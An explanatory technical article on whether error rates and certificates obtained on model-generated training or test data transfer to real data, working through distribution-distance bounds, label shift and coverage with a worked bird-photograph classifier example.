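# When guarantees earned on model-generated training data hold on the real distribution

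## What a guarantee says and about which distribution

Generated data, also called synthetic data, are examples that a model produces, such as images from an image generator, conversations from a language model or labels from an earlier classifier. Developers train on them because real examples are scarce, private or expensive to label. They also increasingly test models on generated data, and sometimes use such data to prove properties of the trained model. The resulting claims of accuracy, robustness or safety are about the generated data, and may not hold for the data the model receives in use.

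Suppose a conservation group wants software to name the birds in photographs from field cameras. It has few labelled photographs, so it prompts an image generator with the name of each species, collects 50,000 images, trains a classifier on 48,000 of them and tests it on the remaining 2,000. The classifier gets 40 of the 2,000 wrong, and the group reports an error rate of 2%. This figure estimates how often the classifier errs on images from that generator under those prompts. Drawing any conclusion about field photographs from it requires a further assumption about how the two kinds of image are related.

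Good performance on generated data may not carry over to real data. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned that texture.

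### Two distributions and two error rates

The real distribution, P, is the source of the inputs and labels that occur in use. The generated distribution, Q, is the source of the examples a generator produces, including their labels. Developers fit a classifier h to a training set and count its mistakes on a test set of examples kept out of training. The error rate of h under P, err_P(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from P, and err_Q(h) is the same quantity for Q. A test set gives an estimate of the error rate under whichever distribution it was drawn from.

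A larger test set makes the estimate more precise, but it still estimates error only on the distribution the test set came from. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives roughly 2,500 as the number of test examples needed to bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point, and doubling the precision takes four times as many. The conservation group could generate ten million test images and know err_Q to within a hundredth of a percentage point without learning anything more about err_P.

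A classifier's error rate depends on the distribution it is tested on. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) trained classifiers on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The same classifiers had error rates of 3.66% on real test photographs, 6.46% on images from one generator and 1.32% on images from another.

Generated data can enter through the inputs, the labels or the test set. The bird generator supplies input images. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) isolates this case by assuming that real and generated inputs follow different distributions but that one rule labels both. Labels can also be generated while the inputs are real. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) models a learner who draws natural inputs in every round, but whose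 labels come from the previous round's model with some probability α and otherwise from the truth. Even when a model is trained only on photographs, its reported score may depend on generated data. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) starts from a small, fixed set of real test data and analyses how generated examples can help to estimate a model's error.

### Four kinds of claim

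People use "guarantee" and "certified" for different kinds of claims, and replacing P with Q weakens each kind in a different way.

A population guarantee is a claim about a rate or average over a distribution, such as "at most 5% errors", usually with a stated confidence. For the bird classifier, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives

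err_Q(h) ≤ 0.02 + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.047

with 95% confidence over the draw of the test set. The theorem is sound, and it bounds the error rate under Q, because the 2,000 images came from Q. Without a further premise, no version of it bounds err_P.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify a language model that judges whether another model's answers are safe. Their bound combines the judge's error on n labelled examples with a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to write down what fine-tuning changed and shrinks as n grows. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts and answers with safety labels, the most compact judges have certified error rates of at most 17% to 23%, with 95% confidence. They state that the guarantee covers the answers of one generator, with its decoding settings, its system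 prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the distribution of user prompts all held fixed. A change to any of these requires recomputing the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution.

Every answer in that setting is model-written, but the guarantee still holds if the judge goes on to monitor the same generator, because that generator's answers are then the judge's real distribution. Problems arise when P and Q differ, and model-written data often cause that difference. This is why the distribution has to be chosen early. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies models that may decline to answer, lists four things to fix before drawing the certification sample: the certification distribution, the confidence score, the grouping of results and the order in which to try thresholds.

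A per-input certificate is a proof about one given input, such as "no change smaller than r alters this prediction". Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, is one way to obtain such a certificate. The proof involves only the classifier, the input and the radius r, not a distribution, so a sound proof about a real photograph holds however little the photograph resembles the training images. It shows that the prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. The share of inputs that receive a certificate does depend on the distribution, so a share measured on generated images may not hold for photographs.

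Inferring such a share from certificates for single examples requires a sample from a named distribution. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) explains how to do this, again with Hoeffding's inequality. If 900 of 1,000 independently drawn examples earn a certificate, then with 95% confidence at least 85.7% of the distribution would earn one. This figure applies only to the distribution the examples were drawn from. A further factor allows for the chance that a certified example still fails under a random perturbation.

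Some "certificates" are actually population guarantees. The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a proof for each input with an approval test that takes much less computation. It guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs both pass the test and have had their prediction changed by an attack. The paper states that this guarantee does not extend to any particular input, class or subgroup. The method also needs calibration inputs from the same distribution as the clean inputs it will be used on, so if it were calibrated on generated images, the guarantee would not hold for photographs.

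Most published figures are measured scores with no proof, such as accuracy on a benchmark or robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the attacks tried). The choice of test examples determines which distribution a score reflects. If the data change, the score is still correct for those examples, but conclusions drawn from it may be wrong. Some conclusions are safer than others. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared real and generated test images for drone vision. For road debris, the generated benchmark picked the same best model as the real one, although the absolute scores shifted and the order of the weaker models was uncertain. A buyer could have used the generated benchmark to choose the best of those models, but an engineer could not have used it to find the error rate. The paper limits even the finding about the best model to the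 task, operating conditions, label scheme and set of models that it examined.

"Training on 48,000 generated images gives accurate bird classifiers" is a claim about the training algorithm, so one good classifier does not establish it. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate the expected loss of a fitted model from the expected loss of the algorithm that produced it. The second averages over random draws of both the n training examples and the test example. Suppose nine runs in ten yield a classifier with 2% errors and the tenth yields one with 40%. The algorithm's expected error is 5.8%, but a team that runs it once will probably report 2%. A held-out set is enough to evaluate a fitted model, but Luo and Barber prove that evaluating the algorithm takes many times n examples if the test can only run the algorithm and not analyse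 it.

In their definitions, P supplies both the training set and the test example. With generated data, Q supplies the training set, while P supplies the inputs the classifier receives in use. A claim about the procedure can then fail in two ways. A new draw from the generator, or from a new version of it, may train a worse classifier, and a classifier trained on any draw may do worse on P than on Q.

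### Measuring the gap between P and Q

Three quantities recur in attempts to relate the real and model-generated distributions. Suppose the field photographs fall into three conditions, and two image generators produce those conditions in proportions that differ from the field's.

| | Daylight | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Generator A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
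| Generator B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. For generator A, that event is "daylight", with probabilities 0.80 and 0.50, so the distance is 0.30. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives the same number, (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30. Generator B's distance is also 0.30.

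The density ratio is how many times likelier an input is under the real distribution P than under the generated distribution Q. For generator A, it is 0.625 for daylight images, 2 for dusk and 4 for night. If labels follow the same rule in both distributions, weighting errors by these ratios converts an error rate under Q into one under P. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of daylight images, 4% of dusk images and 12% of night images. Its error rate on generator A's images is 2.0%. Weighting each mistake by its ratio gives an error rate of 4.1% on real photographs, even though every label is correct and the classifier's error rate within each condition is unchanged.

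Generator B makes no night images, so the ratio for night images is 0.20 / 0, which is infinite. A part of the real distribution is covered if the generator gives it positive probability, and generator B leaves a fifth of the photographs uncovered. Knowing the classifier's exact error rates on daylight and dusk images would only narrow err_P to between 1.7% and 21.7%. The total variation distance is the same for both generators, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

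Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that one distribution's mass must move to turn it into the other, so computing it requires a measure of how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose daylight, dusk and night are successive steps on a scale of darkness. To match the real distribution, generator A must shift 0.15 of its mass one step, from daylight to dusk, and another 0.15 two steps, from daylight to night, which gives a distance of 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.45. Generator B's distance is 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.50. For images, the scale is a choice, and a distance between pixels can rank the same two generators differently from a distance between a network's internal features.

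Two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in total variation, or the reverse. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give the example of two distributions that each put all their mass on a single point. If every real photograph had brightness 0.500 and every generated one 0.501, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.001 and the total variation distance 1, its maximum. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of the reverse. If one distribution has 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 100, and the other has all its mass at 0, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 because the 1% must move 100 units. A statement that generated data are "close" to real data therefore means little unless its author specifies the distance.

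### Shifts in inputs and shifts in labels

The reweighting above relied on the labels being right. Any distribution over inputs and labels factors into the probability of the input, P(x), and the probability of the label given the input, P(y | x). An input shift changes P(x) but keeps P(y | x), as when a generator makes too few night images but labels the birds in them correctly. A label shift, in the sense that matters for generated data, changes P(y | x), so the same image carries a different label. This differs from the common use of the term. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) follows common usage in calling an input shift "covariate shift" and a changed P(y | x) "concept shift", and it keeps "label shift" for a change in class frequencies.

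Generators produce mislabeled examples, often because the prompt is used as the label even when the output doesn't match it. In *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023), the class "crane" means the bird, but the generator draws construction machines. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) found a similar error with "papillon", a dog breed whose name is French for butterfly. Ambiguous names are only one cause. In *Scalability in Building Component Data Annotation* (2024), reviewers flagged 24% of the generated images of building materials as irrelevant to their label. For stucco the figure was 45%, and the images often showed metal or siding. Generated programming tasks can also have wrong labels. *X-Coder* (2026) audited 150 of them by hand and found a wrong reference solution in 12.7%, and wrong expected test outputs at the same rate. Of the wrong outputs, 94% were empty, a fault that a simple filter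 could catch.

A shift in the labels can make a test rank the worse classifier first. Suppose the generated images match field photographs perfectly, but one in ten carries a wrong label, always by the same rule. A classifier that learns the rule has an error rate of 0% under Q and 10% under P. For a classifier that names every bird correctly, the rates are reversed, so a generated test set ranks it second. Exposing the fault takes real labels, since unlabelled photographs would show only that the images match. Dive into Deep Learning gives the limiting case, in which every cat becomes a dog and the inputs stay the same.

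Input shift and label shift are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *G2R Bound* (2019) names both as root causes of the gap between generated and real performance. The crane example contains both, since construction machines are mislabeled and pictures of the bird are missing. Field cameras also rarely photograph construction machines, so P contains almost no examples to compare with the generator's label for them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the usual measures of a change in P(y | x) are ill-defined when the two input distributions do not overlap. It compares labels across pairs of inputs, one from each distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) bases the pairing on optimal transport, the least-cost way to move mass from one distribution to the other, which also defines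 Wasserstein distance.

### Questions to ask of a claim

Once it is clear which kind of claim is on offer and which distribution supplied the evidence, a person judging it has these questions left to answer:

1. If the evidence came from Q, how much larger can the error under P be, and on what assumptions?
2. Does the generator cover the real distribution, and what test would reveal a gap?
3. If the claim concerns attacks, does robustness gained from generated images carry over to real ones?
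4. If it concerns single inputs, what does a certificate establish about a real input, and what share of real inputs can obtain one?
5. How much of the training data was generated, and would another mix with real data lower the error under P?
6. Did the generator itself learn from earlier models' outputs, which over several generations can lead to model collapse, a loss of fidelity to the real distribution?
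7. How many labelled real examples would support a guarantee about P directly?
8. If a language model learned safe behaviour from model-written conversations and documents, does the behaviour persist with real users and real tasks?
9. Does a safety classifier trained on model-written examples catch the harmful inputs that people actually send?
10. Do results from staged safety tests predict what the model does in use?

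## Bounding real-world error from error on generated data

A transfer bound is an upper limit on the error rate on real data, err_P(h). It equals the error rate on generated data, err_Q(h), plus a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. Theorists have proposed several penalties, which differ in what a developer has to measure or assume.

### The total variation bound

Let E be the set of all examples, meaning inputs with their labels, that a classifier h gets wrong. Its real error rate is P(E) and its generated error rate is Q(E). The two probabilities of any event differ by at most the total variation distance, so

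err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + TV(P, Q).

The inequality also holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1. That average is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t, and each of these probabilities differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q).

A classifier with a 2% error rate on generated data, at a distance of 0.10, therefore has an error rate of at most 12% on real data. This is the tightest bound possible from those two numbers alone, because the real distribution could put 0.10 more probability than the generated one on examples the classifier gets wrong. Wrong labels also add to the distance, since P and Q are distributions over inputs and labels together. In the earlier example of perfect images with one wrong label in ten, the distance is 0.10, and the classifier that learned the faulty rule reaches the bound exactly, with no errors on generated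 data and a 10% error rate on real data.

The bound is usually far higher than the actual error rate. Generator A made too few dusk and night images, and its distance from the real distribution was 0.30. The classifier's error rate on generated images was 2.0%, so the bound on its real error rate was 32%, but the actual rate was 4.1%. The bound has to cover a classifier that fails on every dusk and night photograph beyond the share that the generator produced, and this classifier failed on few of them.

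Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, begin from a similar bound and object to it on two grounds. No finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the total variation distance for arbitrary distributions, and the distance covers every possible event, including sets of inputs on which no classifier of the kind in use would err. The first objection matters little for images, because the distance is plainly large. If a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real examples from generated ones, is right with probability a on an even mix of the two, the distance is at least 2a − 1. Odunlami and colleagues had four recent image generators recreate photographs from eight classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and their discriminator separated real from generated images almost perfectly. This puts the distance near 1, where the bound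 is vacuous because it allows an error rate of 100%.

Some work derives the distance between the generated and real distributions from theory instead of measuring it. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) bounds the error of classifiers trained partly on images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. The total variation distance in the bound comes from earlier theorems on how well a GAN learns a distribution, so the guarantee depends on their assumptions about the network and its training.

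### Counting only the errors that a class of classifiers can make

Let H be the class of classifiers that training could return, such as every setting of one network's weights. The main bound of Ben-David and colleagues is

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs, where the set must be the inputs on which some two classifiers in H disagree. The total variation distance between the input distributions is the largest such difference over all sets of inputs, so half the divergence never exceeds it. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_P + err_Q that any single classifier in H achieves, and h* denotes that classifier.

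The proof takes three steps:

1. If h mislabels a real input, then either h* mislabels it or the two disagree. So err_P(h) is at most err_P(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on real inputs.
2. The inputs on which h and h* disagree form one of the sets that define the divergence. So their rate of disagreement on real inputs is at most the rate on generated inputs plus ½ d_HΔH.
3. If h and h* disagree on a generated input, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most err_Q(h) + err_Q(h*).

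Adding these up gives the bound, because err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) is λ.

Suppose all the bird classifiers under consideration give the same answers in daylight and at dusk, and can differ only at night. For generator A, half the divergence is then at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, compared with a total variation distance of 0.30. If h* errs on 2% of night images and h on 12%, λ is 3.6%, and the bound on real-world error falls from 32% to 2.0% + 15% + 3.6% = 20.6%.

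A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a discriminator to distinguish generated inputs from real ones. If the discriminator classifies 20% of generated images as real and 30% of real images as generated, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.50. This estimate alone does not guarantee a bound on real-world error.

One is sampling error. The theorem adds a correction of

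4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers with 1,600 word features, for which v is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each side the correction is about 9.7, when anything above 1 is useless. Bringing it down to 0.10 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each side. The paper leaves the correction out of its experiments and presents the results as an illustration of the theory.

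The other reason is that a discriminator gives a lower estimate of the divergence, but an upper bound on the error requires an upper estimate. A badly trained discriminator would make the generated data look closer to the real data than they are. Finding the best discriminator is computationally intractable in general, even for linear classifiers.

Large networks have the opposite problem because, as *G2R Bound* points out, a network expressive enough to classify photographs can usually also tell real images from GAN images. If H contains such a discriminator and a classifier that gives every input the same label, the two disagree on all of one distribution and none of the other. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound is vacuous even if the trained classifier does well on both kinds of image.

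### Why λ needs real labels

If the generated and real images have the same distribution and h makes no errors on generated data, the bound reduces to err_P(h) ≤ λ. If field biologists would label every photograph as the generator does, λ is 0. If they would label one image in ten differently, every classifier is wrong about each of those images under at least one of the two labellings, so λ is at least 0.10. With only two species and every label reversed, λ is 1. The generated data and the unlabelled photographs are identical in all three cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the cases.

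The same gap undermines the popular remedy of reducing a large divergence by training a feature extractor until a discriminator can no longer tell the two distributions apart from their features. An extractor could achieve this by mapping real sparrows onto generated finches and real finches onto generated sparrows. A classifier that is perfect on generated data would then misname every real bird. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a counterexample of this sort, with a small training error and a small divergence but a large error on the target distribution. In an example from *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), two solutions reach the best possible value of the training objective but have radically different target errors. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), reducing the divergence may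 not be enough when no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible for their product reviews because they know enough about the task to expect that a classifier that gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight will work for both books and kitchenware. They concede that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would have no need to transfer a classifier. With generated data, people can at least audit the generator's labels by hand. A clean audit is evidence that one labelling rule covers both distributions, but it doesn't establish whether a single classifier in H can follow that rule on both.

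### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to other losses. Their discrepancy distance is the largest difference, over pairs of classifiers in H, between the average loss of one measured against the other under P and the same average under Q:

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of | L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′) |.

For the error rate, L(h, h′) is the rate at which h and h′ disagree, so the discrepancy equals half the HΔH-divergence. The discrepancy also applies to models that predict a number, such as a bird's weight, with a loss such as the absolute error.

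Their bound uses two reference classifiers in place of h*: h_P, the best in H on real data, and h_Q, the best in H on generated data. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the real loss of h is at most the sum of

- the real loss of h_P,
- the loss of h measured against h_Q on generated inputs,
- the discrepancy, and
- the loss of h_Q measured against h_P.

The proof repeats the triangle argument, moving only the comparison of h with h_Q from real to generated inputs. (The theorem as printed measures the last item on generated inputs, but the proof yields it on real ones.)

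This version can be much tighter. Suppose training returns a classifier that is the best in H on both distributions and errs on 5% of each, and the discrepancy is 0.02. The sum is 5 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 7%. The bound with λ gives 5 + 2 + 10 = 17%, because it includes the same 5% three times. Mansour and colleagues show that neither bound is always smaller. Their bound still depends on real labels, since nobody can identify h_P or its loss without them.

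They also propose weighting the training examples unequally to shrink the discrepancy, and they prove a limit on how far this can go. If two classifiers in H disagree exactly on a region that contains real inputs but no training examples, no choice of weights can bring the discrepancy below the share of real inputs that fall in that region. If night is such a region for generator B, the discrepancy stays at 0.20 or more no matter how the developer weights the daylight and dusk images.

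### The Wasserstein bound

All the distances so far treat a generated image as either inside or outside a set, and give no credit for being nearly right. The Wasserstein distance, W₁, does give credit, provided that the loss changes gradually. Suppose the losses on two examples z and z′ never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Such a loss is Lipschitz with constant L. Pair up the mass of P and Q in any way that uses all of both. The difference between the average losses is then the average difference within pairs, which is at most L times the average distance within pairs. The best pairing makes that average distance equal to W₁, so

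real loss ≤ generated loss + L · W₁(P, Q).

On the earlier scale of darkness, generator A was at a distance of 0.45. Its classifier's error rate changed most steeply from dusk to night, by 8 points in one step, so the real error rate is at most 2.0 + 8 × 0.45 = 5.6%. This bound is close to the true error rate of 4.1% and far below the 32% bound from total variation.

Generator B has an error rate of 1.6% on generated data and a distance of 0.50, which gives the same ceiling of 1.6 + 8 × 0.50 = 5.6%. But the figure of 8 points can't come from generated data this time, because generator B made no night images. We have to assume that the error rate rises no faster than this in the dark. This assumption, the Lipschitz condition, takes the place of evidence about the photographs the generator didn't cover, so the ceiling is guaranteed only if the assumption is true.

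The example worked because it averaged errors within each condition. On a single image the classifier is either right or wrong, and its loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, which no finite L allows. Odunlami and colleagues get around this by bounding a smoother quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and those that the network outputs. They then convert it into an error rate:

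real error above the best possible ≤ √( 2 (K_Q + L · W₁) ),

where K_Q is the average divergence on generated inputs. Their L combines how steeply the network's log-odds change with how steeply the true label probabilities change. They also assume that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

Because of the square root, the bound can be large even when the Wasserstein distance is small. If both slopes are 1 and the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 5% and 95%, L is about 6.9. With a perfect fit on generated data and a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, the bound then permits 37 percentage points of excess error. Forcing the network to be smoother reduces L but also worsens its fit, so the paper warns that the bound may fall and then rise again. The paper also proves that, with no smoothness requirement, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly optimal on generated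 data and nearly as wrong as possible on real data, however small the Wasserstein distance.

W₁ is also hard to estimate. In d dimensions, the error of the usual estimate from n samples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), so for raw pixels, where d is large, adding samples may barely reduce it.

### Bounds made for generated data

*G2R Bound* adapts the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to classifiers trained on GAN images. Its authors noticed that the proof needs the divergence for only one pair of classifiers, h and h*, and that the search over all other pairs is what makes the penalty explode. They stop the proof before that search:

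err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + λ + | D_Q(h, h*) − D_P(h, h*) |,

where D is the rate at which two classifiers disagree. To estimate the terms, they train a second classifier on labelled real and generated images together and use it as h*. Suppose h errs on 2% of generated images. Suppose also that the second classifier errs on 3% of generated images and 4% of real ones, and that h disagrees with it on 4% of generated images and 9% of real ones. The estimated ceiling is 2 + 7 + 5 = 14%.

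Experiments to test this used three sets of small images (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), with LeNet, an early and simple image network, as the classifier. One group of experiments used training images generated at successive stages of a GAN's training. As the images improved, the disagreement term and the real error both fell. Another group varied how strongly the GAN's training penalised images that did not match their intended class. A stronger penalty reduced λ and the real error, while the disagreement term showed no relation to the real error. The estimated upper bound was never below the measured error and followed its trend, but the version with the HΔH-divergence did not follow it reliably.

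The estimates used 50,000 labelled real images for training and 10,000 for testing. err_P(h) could have been measured directly on those 10,000 test images, with a 95% upper limit only 1.2 points above the observed rate, so the bound adds nothing as a guarantee. It is useful for diagnosis, because a large disagreement term suggests that the generated images look wrong, and a large λ suggests that their labels are wrong or that no classifier in H fits both distributions.

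A related method needs no real labels. Rosenfeld and Garg's *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) keeps h fixed and trains a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h on the source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on unlabelled target data. If the critic disagrees with h on 1% of generated images and 15% of real ones, the method adds 14 points to h's error on generated data to get a ceiling on its real error. The gap between err_P(h) and err_Q(h) is the same difference, computed with the true labels in place of the critic. The ceiling therefore holds, apart from a correction for sample size, as long as the difference is no larger for the true labels than for the critic. That condition can't be checked without real labels, hence the "almost", but the argument for assuming it is that nobody chose those labels to make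 h fail. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), if training finds too weak a critic, the ceiling is deceptively low and the true error may exceed it.

Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, study classifiers that train on a few real images per class and many generated ones. They divide the input space into K regions and bound the real loss by the sum of

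- the loss on the generated distribution,
- the average difference between the classifier's outputs on real and generated samples from the same region,
- the average difference between its outputs on samples of the same kind within a region, which they call local robustness,
- a correction for regions whose share of real samples differs from their share of generated ones, and
- a sampling term that grows with √K and shrinks with the numbers of real and generated samples.

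Nguyen and colleagues assume a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the classifier's output, and at least one generated sample in every region that contains a real one. The bound also needs an unstated assumption about labels. Suppose every generated image is labelled "finch", every real photograph shows a sparrow, and the classifier always answers "finch". Its outputs are identical everywhere and its loss on generated data is 0, but it misclassifies every real photograph. To rule out this case, the labels within each region must agree, so that similar outputs also mean similar losses. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that generalisation can be strong even when the two distributions are far apart, provided that the model treats them as similar and has a low loss on generated data. This conclusion also requires the labels to agree.

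The sampling term is large. Most of the experiments use 16 real and 500 generated images per class and twice as many regions as classes. With a loss capped at 1 and 95% confidence, the sampling term is then about 0.5 for any number of classes, before the other terms in the bound are added. The regions also come from clustering the training images, but a sampling term of this kind normally requires regions chosen without looking at the sample.

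The bound has better support as a guide to training. The researchers added the two output differences as penalties when fine-tuning CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 87.0%, compared with 86.3% for the best earlier method and 84.2% with real images alone. But the 87.0% comes from a single random seed, while the others are averages over three, so the margin over the earlier method is uncertain. On the four datasets where they compared training with and without both penalties, the penalties raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. They also tracked the output differences during training on two datasets, and lower values generally went with higher accuracy.

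### Computing the bounds and ranking generators

Suppose a developer has labelled generated data and unlabelled real inputs. The table lists what each bound still lacks and what makes it vacuous.

| Bound | Available without real labels | Missing | Exceeds 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Generated error; a lower limit on the distance | An upper limit on the distance | A discriminator is almost always right |
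| Ben-David and colleagues | Generated error; a lower estimate of the divergence | λ | H contains a near-perfect discriminator |
| Mansour and colleagues | A lower estimate of the discrepancy; the loss against h_Q | h_P and its real loss | As for HΔH, if the loss is the error rate |
| Wasserstein | Generated loss; a rough estimate of the distance | How steeply the loss or the true labels change | L · W₁ is large |
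| *G2R Bound* | Generated error | λ and the disagreement term | No classifier in H fits both distributions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Generated loss; differences between outputs | Real losses by region; agreement of labels | Regions hold few real samples |

An estimated distance can help rank sources of training data even when the error bound it gives is too loose to be useful. In the product-review experiments, the estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was by itself well above ½, the error of random guessing on a task with two labels. But the more distant a product category was from clothing, the worse its classifiers did on clothing reviews. The discriminator in those experiments was linear, like the classifiers. A powerful discriminator would score every generator near 1, so its scores couldn't be used to rank them.

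Even a sensible discriminator can rank generators wrongly, because it doesn't use the labels. Suppose generator C makes perfect images but mislabels one in ten by a consistent rule, while generator D labels everything correctly but half its divergence from the real data is 0.05. A classifier trained on C's images makes no errors on generated data, so the terms of the bound that a developer can compute add up to 0%. A classifier trained on D's images has a 2% error rate on generated data, so its terms add up to 7%. Ranking the generators by these terms puts C first, even though C's classifier errs on 10% of real photographs and D's errs on at most 7% if λ is negligible.

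The error rate on generated images may be a better guide than any bound for choosing among classifiers trained on one generator's images. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network architectures only on generated images and tested them on real ones. Within each of the four generators, the error rates on generated and real images had a nearly linear relation, which accounted for 92% of the variation for the best generator. The researchers attribute this relation to how the networks tend to learn, since the generated images are so easy to tell from real ones that they do not guarantee it by themselves. A developer who wants to rely on the relation for a new generator needs labelled real images to check that it holds.

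## Testing whether generated data cover the real distribution

Generator A made too few night images and generator B made none, yet both were at a total variation distance of 0.30 from the field photographs. A classifier can learn to identify birds at night from enough of generator A's images, but not from any number of generator B's. Odunlami and colleagues build their theory on this difference. They assume, as before, that one rule labels both real and generated inputs, and ask what a low error rate on generated data implies if the generator covers all, part or none of the real distribution.

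### Full coverage and the density ratio

Suppose no input is more than R times likelier under the real distribution than under the generated one, so that R is a ceiling on the density ratio. The inputs that a classifier h gets wrong then have at most R times as much probability under P as under Q, which gives

err_P(h) ≤ R · err_Q(h).

If R is 5 and the error rate on generated data is 1%, the error rate on real data is at most 5%. Generator A's ratios were 0.625, 2 and 4, so R is the largest, 4. Its classifier had an error rate of 2.0% on generated images, so the error rate on real images is at most 8.0%. The actual rate was 4.1%, and the total variation bound was 32%.

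This ceiling falls in proportion to the error on generated data, whereas the total variation bound never falls below the distance. When the ratio is at most 5, the distance can still be as large as 0.80. With a 1% error rate on generated data, the total variation bound would then allow an error rate of 81% on real data, while this ceiling allows 5%. If some labels are partly random, so that even the best classifier makes mistakes, the same inequality holds for the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error.

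*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), a forerunner of this theory, gives an example in which the error on real data exactly reaches the ceiling of R times the error on generated data. Generated inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. Real inputs all lie above 0.9, so R is 10. The only classifiers available output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the generated data is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of generated inputs above 0.9. If the real labels above 0.9 are also 1, this classifier is wrong about every real input, so its real error is 100%, which equals the ceiling of 10 × 10%.

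Weighting the generated examples by their density ratios solves the problem if the generator labels inputs above 0.9 correctly, because only those examples then count and training moves the threshold to 1. But if the generator mislabels that region and the real labels there are 0, the unweighted classifier is perfect on real data and the reweighted one is always wrong. The labelled generated data and the unlabelled real inputs are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to reweight.

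The ratio also affects how quickly training on generated data reduces the real error. When training and real data have the same distribution, Odunlami and colleagues bound the error above the best possible by a constant times

√( ε + c/√n ),

where n is the number of training examples. The term ε measures how far the best network in the class falls short of the true label probabilities, and c depends on the size of the class and the confidence required. Generated training data with a ratio of at most R leave the form of this bound unchanged but multiply it by √R, which is about 2.2 for R = 5. If ε is negligible, cancelling that factor takes R² = 25 times as many examples. These figures describe the guarantee, and actual training may need far fewer.

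A bound also holds under a weaker condition, where the ratio can be arbitrarily large but its square has a finite average over generated data. This bound shrinks more slowly. When ε is zero, it shrinks like n^(−1/8) instead of n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples instead of 16.

In a simulation of full coverage, real points filled a ring and generated points filled a disk that contained it. Small networks trained on either kind of point improved at similar speeds on real test points. But with few training examples, results from generated points varied much more across the 100 runs, because by chance few of those points might land in the ring. Odunlami and colleagues therefore recommend planning for many more generated examples than the number of real examples needed.

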